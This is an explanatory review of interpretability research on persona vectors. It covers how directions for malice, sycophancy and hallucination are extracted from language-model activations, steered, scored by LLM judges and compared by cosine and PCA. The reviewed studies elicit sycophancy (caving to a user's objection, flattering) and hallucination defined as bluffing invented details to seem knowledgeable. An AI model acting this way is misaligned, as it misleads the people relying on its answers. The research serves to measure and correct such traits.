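# Persona vectors and the dimensions of an AI assistant's character

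## Trait directions and what "one axis or several" means

A persona vector is a direction in a large language model's internal activity that tracks a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a habit of making things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). Researchers compute the vector by averaging the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and subtracting the average when it does not. Other groups have since done this for hundreds of traits. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues proposed another direction, which tracks how far a model is from its default character as an assistant.

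These results leave open how many dimensions such a character has. Malice, sycophancy and fabrication might all be measures of distance from the good assistant, in which case a developer could monitor and correct a single number. Or they might vary separately, so that a model could become more sycophantic without any change in its measured malice. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the single dimension as appealing because tuning a model to act well in one respect might improve it in many. It presents this as mildly good news for relatively weak AI systems but expresses doubt that it carries over to superintelligence. For instance, a "goodness" direction could put too much weight on social consensus and still match real goodness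 most of the time.

### The assistant as a character

Developers make an AI assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust a network's parameters until it predicts the text of a huge collection of documents, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People wrote most of those documents and appear in many of them, so good prediction requires some model of how different people talk and what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he is after the same job. Continuing the story well requires keeping track of both characters' aims. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to simulate "personas".

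Next, in post-training, developers train the network further on dialogues between a user and a character labeled "Assistant", so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Lu and colleagues list the usual methods as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification. The result is the default assistant persona, the character that answers when nobody has asked the model to play another. The model can still produce other characters, and will usually speak as a ghost or a pirate if instructed to at the start of a conversation.

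Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pre-training, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Research on trait directions requires only that a model's text can be more or less malicious or sycophantic, and that something measurable inside the model varies with that difference. "Malice" here refers to a property of the text, and whether anything in the network feels malicious is a separate question.

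### Activations and directions

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model used in many studies of persona vectors, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper and three specify a point in a room, 3,584 numbers specify a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where lengths and angles can be measured in the usual way.

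The layers do not each start afresh. Each one reads a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own contribution to it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update in two steps, leaving out a rescaling:

h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the activation that enters the layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's activation separately. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, what it adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to measure and intervene.

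A direction is an arrow in this space whose length does not matter. The projection of an activation on a direction says how far the activation lies along it. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), explain it as dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line. In numbers, one scales the direction to length 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. That sum is the dot product, a · b. Dividing the dot product of any two arrows by both their lengths gives their cosine similarity:

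cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

The use of trait directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people mean at least three things by it. The first is that pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, differ along one shared line. The second is that a linear formula can read the concept off an activation. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept in the output without changing other concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also separate a strong version, on which every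 feature is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two older models, represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but whether malice or sycophancy is one of the features represented as directions has to be tested by experiment.

### Steering and the LLM judge

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction v to the model's activations h while it writes: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the trait. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) add the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply, and scale it so that strengths are comparable across layers.

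Steering a model too strongly along a trait direction makes its text incoherent. When Izawa and colleagues amplified traits in two small models, coherence collapsed, yet scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, changed by at most half a percent for every trait except hallucination. Experiments that steer one trait and measure another need to rule out incoherence, because garbled replies will also get odd scores for kindness or honesty.

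Steering experiments produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so researchers use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to score how strongly each reply shows a trait. Izawa and colleagues have GPT-4.1-mini score each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared the same judge with four human annotators, who marked which of two opposite traits each of 100 replies expressed, or chose "hard to tell". Any two annotators agreed on 76% of the replies on average, and the judge agreed with the annotators on 73%. The judge is thus about as reliable as another human annotator, whose ratings would also be fairly noisy.

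### Geometry, causation and dimensionality

Suppose a toy model has two dimensions, with malice in the direction u = (1, 0) and sycophancy in the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Steering toward malice by adding 2u moves an activation at (1, 1) to (3, 1). Its projection on v rises from 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The increase of 1.2 is 2 times the cosine, and it would be the same from any starting point.

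A researcher could avoid the side effect in this case by adding the direction u − 0.6v = (0.64, −0.48). It is perpendicular to v, so adding it raises the malice reading without changing the sycophancy reading. A cosine of 0.6 therefore means that two directions only partly overlap.

Nor does the arithmetic settle whether the replies become more sycophantic. Later layers transform the activation in non-linear ways, and the judge sees only the finished text. To ask whether malice and sycophancy are "one axis" is to run together three questions that need different evidence:

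- Geometry: do the trait directions point the same way? Cosines answer this.
- Causation: does pushing one trait change the model's behaviour on another? This takes steering and a judge. The change in the other trait is its spillover.
- Dimensionality: how many axes describe all the variation among many traits or characters at once? No single pair of traits can answer this.

A one-axis view and a several-axes view make different predictions on each.

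| | One axis | Several axes |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Cosines near 1 between any two undesirable traits, and near −1 between an undesirable trait and a desirable one | High cosines within families of related traits, and cosines near 0 between families |
| Causation | Steering any trait shifts all the others, and the effect of A on B matches the effect of B on A | Steering a trait shifts its own family and leaves the rest about where they were |
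| Dimensionality | One component holds nearly all the variance | The variance spreads over about as many components as there are families |

In a milder version of the one-axis view, one axis dominates but lesser ones exist, so the dispute is about how dominant it is. Beckmann and Butlin expect the number of dimensions to fall between the extremes. They argue that one dimension is too few to capture the meaningful differences among personas, while a persona space with as many dimensions as the residual stream would have hardly any structure.

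### How large a cosine is large

Two random directions in two dimensions have a cosine above 0.6 or below −0.6 more than half the time, but in 3,584 dimensions this would almost never happen by chance.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) briefly derives why two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions are rotated together so that one lies along the first coordinate axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and each coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 3,584, the standard deviation is about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.6 is about 36 standard deviations from the mean.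 *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as the limit of chance for vectors that represent documents, and by that standard even a cosine of 0.05 is borderline.

Given this baseline, a cosine near zero is no sign that the model specifically separates two traits, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions. Small cosines above the baseline are also weak evidence that two traits are related. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Some of that overlap may have nothing to do with meaning. The baseline calculation also assumes that vectors are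 equally likely to point in any direction. If the vectors in a study vary along only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable. It is safest to treat 0.017 as the minimum noise.

Cosines also depend on the choice of scale. Doubling the second coordinate in the toy model changes v to (0.6, 1.6) and lowers its cosine with u from 0.6 to 0.35, though nothing about malice or sycophancy has changed. Park and colleagues show that training does not single out one correct scale, at least at the model's output, because stretching the vectors for the output words and compensating in the vectors for the context leaves the predictions exactly the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that computing a difference between two averages doesn't require choosing a scale, but computing cosines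 or principal components does. Using the model's own coordinates is a reasonable default choice.

### Counting the axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each of these directions, called principal components, has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance along it.

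One way to report the result is to count components up to a threshold. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 of them, depending on the model, to cover 70% of the variance among role vectors, which are average activations of a model playing a given character. The participation ratio does without a threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. If one component has all the variance, the ratio is 1. If n components share it equally, the ratio is n. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2, so three unequal dimensions count as two. The largest component in this example also holds 67% of the variance. One author could report a dominant axis and another could report two effective dimensions, and both would be right.

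Researchers normally subtract the average vector before running PCA, which can change the result completely. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Yao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity in general terms, and it affects how many axes a set of persona vectors appears to have. In a hypothetical set of 100 trait directions of length 1, suppose every pair has a cosine of 0.3, about 18 standard deviations above chance. Without the subtraction, the largest component holds 31% of the total and the participation ratio is about 10. With it, the part that all the directions share disappears, the rest spreads out evenly, and the ratio is 99. PCA after the subtraction would therefore show no common axis, even though the cosines are strong evidence of one.

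### When the answers disagree

Ong and colleagues studied all three questions in the same models, though their 67 behaviours (concision, refusal, depth of explanation and so on) describe an assistant's working habits more than its character. They steered the behaviours one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and had a judge score every reply on all 67 to measure how steering each behaviour affected the others. Between 33% and 50% of these effects were statistically significant. The cosines between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the best of several adjusted similarity measures reached 23%.

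Part of the reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same spillover from u to v as from v to u. But among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made its replies less thorough.

The same matrix appears to have only a few effective dimensions, even though the cosines predict very little. A single pattern, running from elaborate replies to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance, and Ong and colleagues report a participation ratio of 4.6–4.9, compared with 23–26 after shuffling. A component with 64% of the variance limits the ratio to about 2.4 (1/0.64²), so the two figures cannot come from the same eigenvalues. Presumably they prepared the matrix differently for each.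 The pattern does not seem to come from a judge that lumps behaviours together, because the leading pattern accounted for only 8.6–10.0% of the variance in replies without steering.

High variance along a direction also doesn't guarantee that it can be used to control behaviour. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looked for the Big Five, the standard model of human personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and found that the directions of greatest variance did not work for steering.

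The side effects of training a trait into a model can also be asymmetric. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), which calls these effects "spillover", tested whether the effect of trait A on trait B predicts the effect of B on A. The correlation was 0.56 under a form of reinforcement learning, but 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example replies. Fine-tuning a model on a worrying trait is therefore a poor way to find out which harmless traits would induce the worrying one if trained.

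## How a direction for malice, sycophancy or hallucination is extracted

Chen and colleagues' method starts from a written description of a trait. Izawa and colleagues re-implemented it for six traits in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three of the traits are relevant to safety: malice (called "evil" in most papers), sycophancy and hallucination. The others are humour, passion and a defeatist character they call "loser".

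### The definitions

In shortened form, Izawa and colleagues define the safety traits as follows:

- Malice: the model seeks to harm and manipulate people out of hatred, uses deception and cruelty to do so, and takes satisfaction in their pain.
- Sycophancy: the model puts pleasing the user first. It praises and agrees, and adapts its views to the user's even at the cost of accuracy.
- Hallucination: when the model does not know something, it makes up plausible details in order to seem knowledgeable.

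The definition of hallucination here is close to bluffing. It is narrower than common usage, which often covers any false statement by a language model, including errors it picked up from its training text. It also overlaps with the definition of sycophancy, since both describe a model that gives up accuracy to make a good impression. If the two directions are similar, the wording of the definitions may be part of the reason.

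### From prompts to a vector

Each trait has five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In each pair, the "target" prompt tells the model to show the trait and the "neutral" prompt discourages it. In one pair for hallucination, the target prompt tells the model to make up a plausible answer rather than admit uncertainty, and the neutral prompt tells it to acknowledge its limits and never fabricate. Each trait also has 20 questions that give the model a chance to show it. For malice, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) includes a question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

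The model answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 100 responses with target prompts and 100 with neutral ones. The researcher then does the following:

1. Record the activation at one layer for every token of a response and average over the tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, a response of any length becomes a single list of 3,584 numbers.
2. Average these lists over the 100 target responses, and separately over the 100 neutral responses.
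3. Subtract the neutral average from the target average.

As a formula:

v = (1/|T|) Σ h(x) for x in T − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) for x in N

where T is the set of target responses, N the set of neutral responses, and h(x) the average activation over the tokens of response x. To steer, Izawa and colleagues add αv at every token of a new response. Because v keeps its original length, α = 1 moves the activation by the whole distance between the two averages.

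Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so whatever the model computes about the topics, such as wallets or neighbours, should mostly cancel. Any other difference between the sets stays in the vector, so if malicious replies are also shorter or use more exclamation marks, the vector will partly track length and punctuation.

The "neutral" prompts for malice instruct the model to show compassion and care for humanity, and those for humour instruct it to keep a serious tone. The malice vector therefore runs from kindness to malice, rather than from ordinary behaviour to malice. All the neutral prompts also open with the same sentence, which describes the model as a helpful assistant. This could make different traits look more alike than they are. Suppose that p and q are the average activations for two traits, n is a neutral average that both share, and all three are perpendicular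 and of length 1. The dot product of p − n and q − n is then 1, and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, although the cosine of p and q is 0. The rest of each neutral prompt differs from trait to trait, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

### Choosing a layer

The procedure gives a different vector at every layer, and the researcher has to pick one. Izawa and colleagues started with the layers that they say Chen and colleagues found most effective in a search of every fourth layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, they used layer 16 for hallucination and layer 20 for every other trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 16 for every trait.

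The best layer varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned all the layers of four models for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. The best were layers 12–16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 17–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits and most often got the strongest effect at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one layer at about half the model's depth for all traits, while *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) picks the layer with the highest score for each trait, among layers where coherence stays at 50 or above.

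A meaningful cosine similarity between two traits requires taking both vectors from the same layer, even if that layer isn't the best one for either trait. A cosine between the malice vector at layer 20 and the hallucination vector at layer 16 would reflect differences between the layers as well as between the traits.

### Scoring trait and coherence

To test a vector, Izawa and colleagues use it to steer the model on 20 new questions and pass the replies to the LLM judge. They give the judge the question, the reply and a short description of the trait, and instruct it to output a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present) or mark the reply as a refusal. To get a finer score than a single number would give, they take the judge's 20 most likely next tokens and average those that are whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by probability.

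A separate prompt defines a coherence scale from 0 to 100. Zero means text that is not valid English, 50 means a reply that rambles, and 100 means a reply that shows clear understanding and "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". The prompt also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. These instructions conflict when the trait under study is hallucination, because a reply full of confident inventions could count as coherent or not.

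Three people checked the judge by comparing pairs of replies and choosing the one with more of the trait, or the more coherent one. They agreed with the judge on 93% of the trait pairs and 92% of the coherence pairs. This is well above the 73% agreement that Geng and colleagues found, but the task was much easier because one reply in each pair had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The check therefore provides little evidence about smaller differences. *PERSONA* (2026) used three different models as judges of replies steered toward the ten poles of the Big Five, and all three gave steadily higher scores as steering got stronger.

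### Coherence collapses sooner when a trait is amplified

Izawa and colleagues found that subtracting a trait vector reduced coherence only once the steering was excessive, while adding it reduced coherence earlier and more steeply in both models and for all six traits. They attribute the difference to how unusual the resulting text is, since amplifying malice moves the model away from what it would normally write and suppressing malice moves it closer.

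For the scored sample replies from Qwen2.5-7B, the system prompt already contained an instruction to show the trait, and steering amplified it.

| α | Humour: trait score | Humour: coherence | "Loser": trait score | "Loser": coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
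| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At α = 2, the humorous answer to a question about recycling consists largely of the word "like" but still scores 69 for humour, so a high trait score alone does not show that a model has taken on a character.

Standard tests mostly fail to detect the collapse in coherence. MMLU scores barely changed for any trait except hallucination. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, but only after coherence had dropped. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, tracked coherence poorly in Qwen2.5-7B and somewhat better in Llama-3.1-8B.

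For each vector, Raj chose a strength meant to lower accuracy by at most three percentage points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. At those strengths, accuracy on 64 school-level maths problems still fell by ten points on average, though with so few problems, most of the drops for individual vectors could have been chance.

### Three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering damages coherence because the residual stream holds so much besides the trait, so they looked for where the trait enters it. Using the same difference of averages, they computed vectors for the inputs and outputs of every attention and MLP step. The trait direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and hardly changed afterward. Adding the vector to that layer's attention output amplified traits strongly,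 while adding vectors to MLP outputs had little effect.

An attention layer's output is the sum of the contributions of several heads that work in parallel. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product between its trait vector and the trait vector of the whole layer. In each model, three heads, which they call "style modulation heads", scored high for all six traits: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

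Two experiments support a causal role for these heads. In the first, steering a single head raised trait scores, though the most effective head varied by trait. The second used a system prompt to elicit a trait in Qwen2.5-7B and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect.

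Steering only the three heads also did less damage to coherence. Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer by the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 60.7 through the heads and 17.8 through the residual stream after the MLP, where steering is usually applied. The heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, which covered both amplifying and suppressing each of the six traits. The three exceptions in Llama-3.1-8B were for amplifying malice, sycophancy and hallucination.

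The six traits can still be distinct even though they pass through the same three heads. Each head in Qwen2.5-7B outputs 128 numbers, so the three together can write to the residual stream in up to 384 independent directions. Malice and humour could use the same heads and still have perpendicular vectors, and zeroing those heads would remove both. Izawa and colleagues extracted a separate vector for each trait at each head. Sharing heads does affect how large a cosine to expect by chance. Random vectors in 384 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.017 in all 3,584 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.1 between two traits would be less remarkable if both came from these heads.

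Shared heads might also reflect how the experiment elicits traits. It uses a system prompt to instruct the model to show each trait, so a head that passes on such instructions would look important for all of them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a head like this, which shifted attention toward the persona's description by nearly the same amount for three kinds of sycophantic persona. Another head shifted its attention even more, but removing it barely changed the output, so attention patterns alone do not show which heads matter.

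Sycophancy may work differently when nobody has asked for it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined cases where a user disputes a correct answer and the model gives in. The 32 heads in Gemma-3 whose activity best predicted giving in attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, which contains the user's objection.

The three-head result may also be specific to small models. Izawa and colleagues found effective heads spread over several layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the best layer in the Qwen model varied by trait.

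### How hallucination differs

In Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination has a different location from the other five traits. Its best layer for steering the residual stream is 16 rather than 20, and its best attention layer is 19 rather than 20. When Izawa and colleagues steered hallucination through individual heads, they used heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 instead of the three heads shared by the other traits, even though those three also score high for hallucination. But in Llama-3.1-8B they used the same layer and heads for all six traits, so the separate location could be specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

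Hallucination is also the exception on MMLU. Izawa and colleagues do not explain why, but it makes sense that a vector built from invented answers would interfere with a test of knowledge. A reply can be malicious or flattering whatever the model knows, but a confident answer is a hallucination only when the model lacks the information. A single direction that made replies more confident could not capture whether the model has that information.

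Sycophancy and hallucination are also harder to suppress than malice, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. On a measure of how well steering the heads suppresses a trait while keeping the text coherent, malice scored 100, sycophancy 91 and hallucination 73.

Raj also found that the sycophancy and hallucination vectors behaved differently in free text. A judge scored replies from four models on a scale of 0 to 4. Sycophancy scored 1.35 with its vector subtracted, 2.29 without the vector and 2.77 with it added. Hallucination scored 1.86 without its vector and about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. This may be because any disturbance makes a model less accurate, which would hide the effect of the direction itself. The hallucination vector worked better when the models only had to choose between two answers to questions about common misconceptions, moving their choices the intended way in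 seven of eight cases.

### Changes to the recipe

A model may ignore or refuse a prompt, so many groups discard responses that do not show the intended behavior. *Persona Matters* explicitly contrasts each trait with its opposite and keeps a response only if a judge scores it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence, a step it credits to Chen and colleagues.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted the method to models that have only been through pre-training and do not reliably follow system prompts. They describe a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and have the model continue a story in which Alex finds the wallet. They also fix the length of the added vector:

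h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.5 always means a push half as long as the activation. Without such a rule, strengths are hard to compare. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used vectors of length 1 and needed a coefficient of 2,000 in Gemma 2 27B but only 200 in Qwen 3 32B, where activations are much shorter.

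Contrastive activation addition, an older method that Raj uses, replaces free text with questions that have two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. It records the activation at the position of the answer. The two texts differ only in the answer, so the contrast is more controlled than with free text. But picking a sycophantic option from a list may not involve the same processing as writing a sycophantic reply.

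Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use trait directions to measure a model's personality rather than change it. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, adds a third prompt that asks for neither pole of a trait. For extraversion, say, it finds the average activation of the model when it is extraverted (h₊), introverted (h₋) and under the neutral prompt (h₀). It then works out how far along the line from h₋ to h₊ the neutral average falls:

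k = (h₀ − h₋) · (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖²

A judge scores the extraverted and introverted replies, and their average scores are s₊ and s₋ respectively. The model's score is s₋ + k(s₊ − s₋). If the introverted replies average 10, the extraverted ones average 90, and k is 0.3, the model's score is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34.

The method is attractive because its scores can be more stable. Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten versions of the questions. For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation was 2.5, compared with 15.3 when a judge scored replies directly and 10.5 and 12.8 on two standard questionnaires. But for agreeableness, the method was hardly more stable than direct scoring.

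A stable score can still be wrong. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, interpolation gave 32 and direct scoring gave 12, and the smaller spread does not show which is more accurate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral average may not lie on the line between the poles, in which case the projection loses whatever distinguishes it from both. They also limit k to values between 0 and 1, so a model that is more agreeable by default than when told to be agreeable gets the same score as the agreeable pole. They note that the directions for different traits can correlate, so a score for one trait may partly reflect another.

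### What a steering test establishes

When adding a vector makes replies more sycophantic, controls are needed to show that the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. Raj compared trait vectors with random vectors of the same length, random vectors that disturbed unrelated answers as much as the trait vectors did, and vectors extracted from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. The trait vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points, while all three kinds of control had effects near zero.

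Some studies don't run such controls. Zeng and colleagues, for example, say they did not test random or shuffled vectors. Some models also fail the controls. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with vectors for simple tasks. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, and vectors for other tasks had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors for other tasks had slightly larger effects.

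The choice of layer and strength can also mislead. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) studied directions for concepts such as Paris in 17 models. With a fixed coefficient, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer, but the same procedure displaced activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model. The trend was no longer significant once the researchers scaled the steering strength to the activations and chose the layer and strength on separate data. They recommend three tests: the direction should promote its concept, a direction for a rival concept should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither.

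A vector that passes these tests may not be the only one that works. Kelkar and colleagues tried to make models less sycophantic with vectors for a Skeptic, a Judge and a Devil's Advocate, which Lu and colleagues had extracted without reference to sycophancy. On average, these achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although their absolute cosine similarity with that vector was below 0.17. The Gemma result is more convincing because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in Qwen. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait vectors from very early in pre-training could steer the finished model, although their cosine similarity with vectors from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3. They also tried other ways of eliciting a trait, and all of them gave working vectors, which brought out different sides of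 the trait. The phrase "the sycophancy direction" is therefore imprecise, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the lack of a unique vector as a general problem.

A direction that detects a trait may also fail to produce it when added to the model's activations. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested its trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B by classification, and the projection perfectly separated new responses with the trait from those without it. This is good evidence that the direction can detect the trait in similar text, but it does not show what adding the direction would do. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions in the outputs of single attention heads that reliably indicate a concept but suppress it when added.

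According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a layer can contain a concept in a non-linear form that a difference of averages does not capture, so a vector that has no effect is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Sometimes no vector can be extracted, as when gpt-oss-20b refused to write the malicious examples that Zeng and colleagues needed.

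## How closely trait directions line up with one another

Most published cosines between trait directions are for the Big Five. Research groups disagree about how much these five directions overlap, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they built the directions.

### Overlap among the Big Five

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) used BIG5-CHAT, a dataset of conversational texts labeled high or low for each trait. For each trait, they ran 5,000 high texts and 5,000 low ones through a model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted the low average from the high average to get a direction at each layer. They then merged these into one direction, giving more weight to the layers that best separated high from low. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though they do not name a model in their table of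 cosines.

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.479 |

Only the cosine between conscientiousness and extraversion, 0.036, is close to what chance would produce. Every negative cosine involves neuroticism. Reversing that direction, so that it runs toward emotional stability, makes all ten cosines positive, with an average of 0.39. The directions toward the ends of the five traits that people usually consider desirable therefore partly align.

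The five directions are still far from lying along a single axis. Their participation ratio (without subtracting the average) is about 2.9 out of a possible 5, and the largest component holds about 52% of the total. For n directions of length 1, this ratio is n² divided by the sum of all the squared cosines, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself, which here gives 25/8.6.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the five directions lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace, because three principal components explain 93–96% of the variance in each of four models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only five directions. Subtracting their average leaves at most four dimensions, so three components would explain 75% of the variance even if the directions were perpendicular and equally long.

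Extraversion and openness have the largest overlap in the table, which may be partly due to a shared tone. In the sample replies, a model steered toward openness writes "It's always exciting to try new techniques". It writes "It's always great to catch up over coffee" when steered toward extraversion, and "It's always great to have someone there to help" when steered toward agreeableness. These are only three examples, but cheerful enthusiasm could raise a judge's score for all three traits.

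Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, also found a high cosine between extraversion and openness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the same dataset but a different method, logistic regression. For each trait, it fits a weight for every number in the activation, so that the weighted sum separates texts high in the trait from texts low in it. The list of weights serves as the trait's direction.

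*PERSONA* has a separate vector for each end of each trait, ten in all, which its authors extracted from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Chen and colleagues' method. They describe the vectors as "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly perpendicular, but several cosines between different traits are large:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
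| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

Directions for opposite ends of the same trait, such as outgoing and solitary, have strongly negative cosines with each other. When a set includes opposites, the average cosine over all pairs is uninformative because positive and negative values cancel. For example, the average cosine among Geng and colleagues' 385 trait directions is 0.003, yet the largest component explains 36.6% of the variance.

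*PERSONA* attributes the large cosines to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable and outgoing people impulsive. But the second stereotype doesn't appear in Bhandari and colleagues' table, where extraversion and conscientiousness are almost perpendicular. If the careless vector points roughly opposite to the dependable one, the cosine of 0.635 in *PERSONA* would mean that the same two traits are strongly opposed. A stereotype common in training text should have shown up in both studies, so the method or the model must account for some of the difference.

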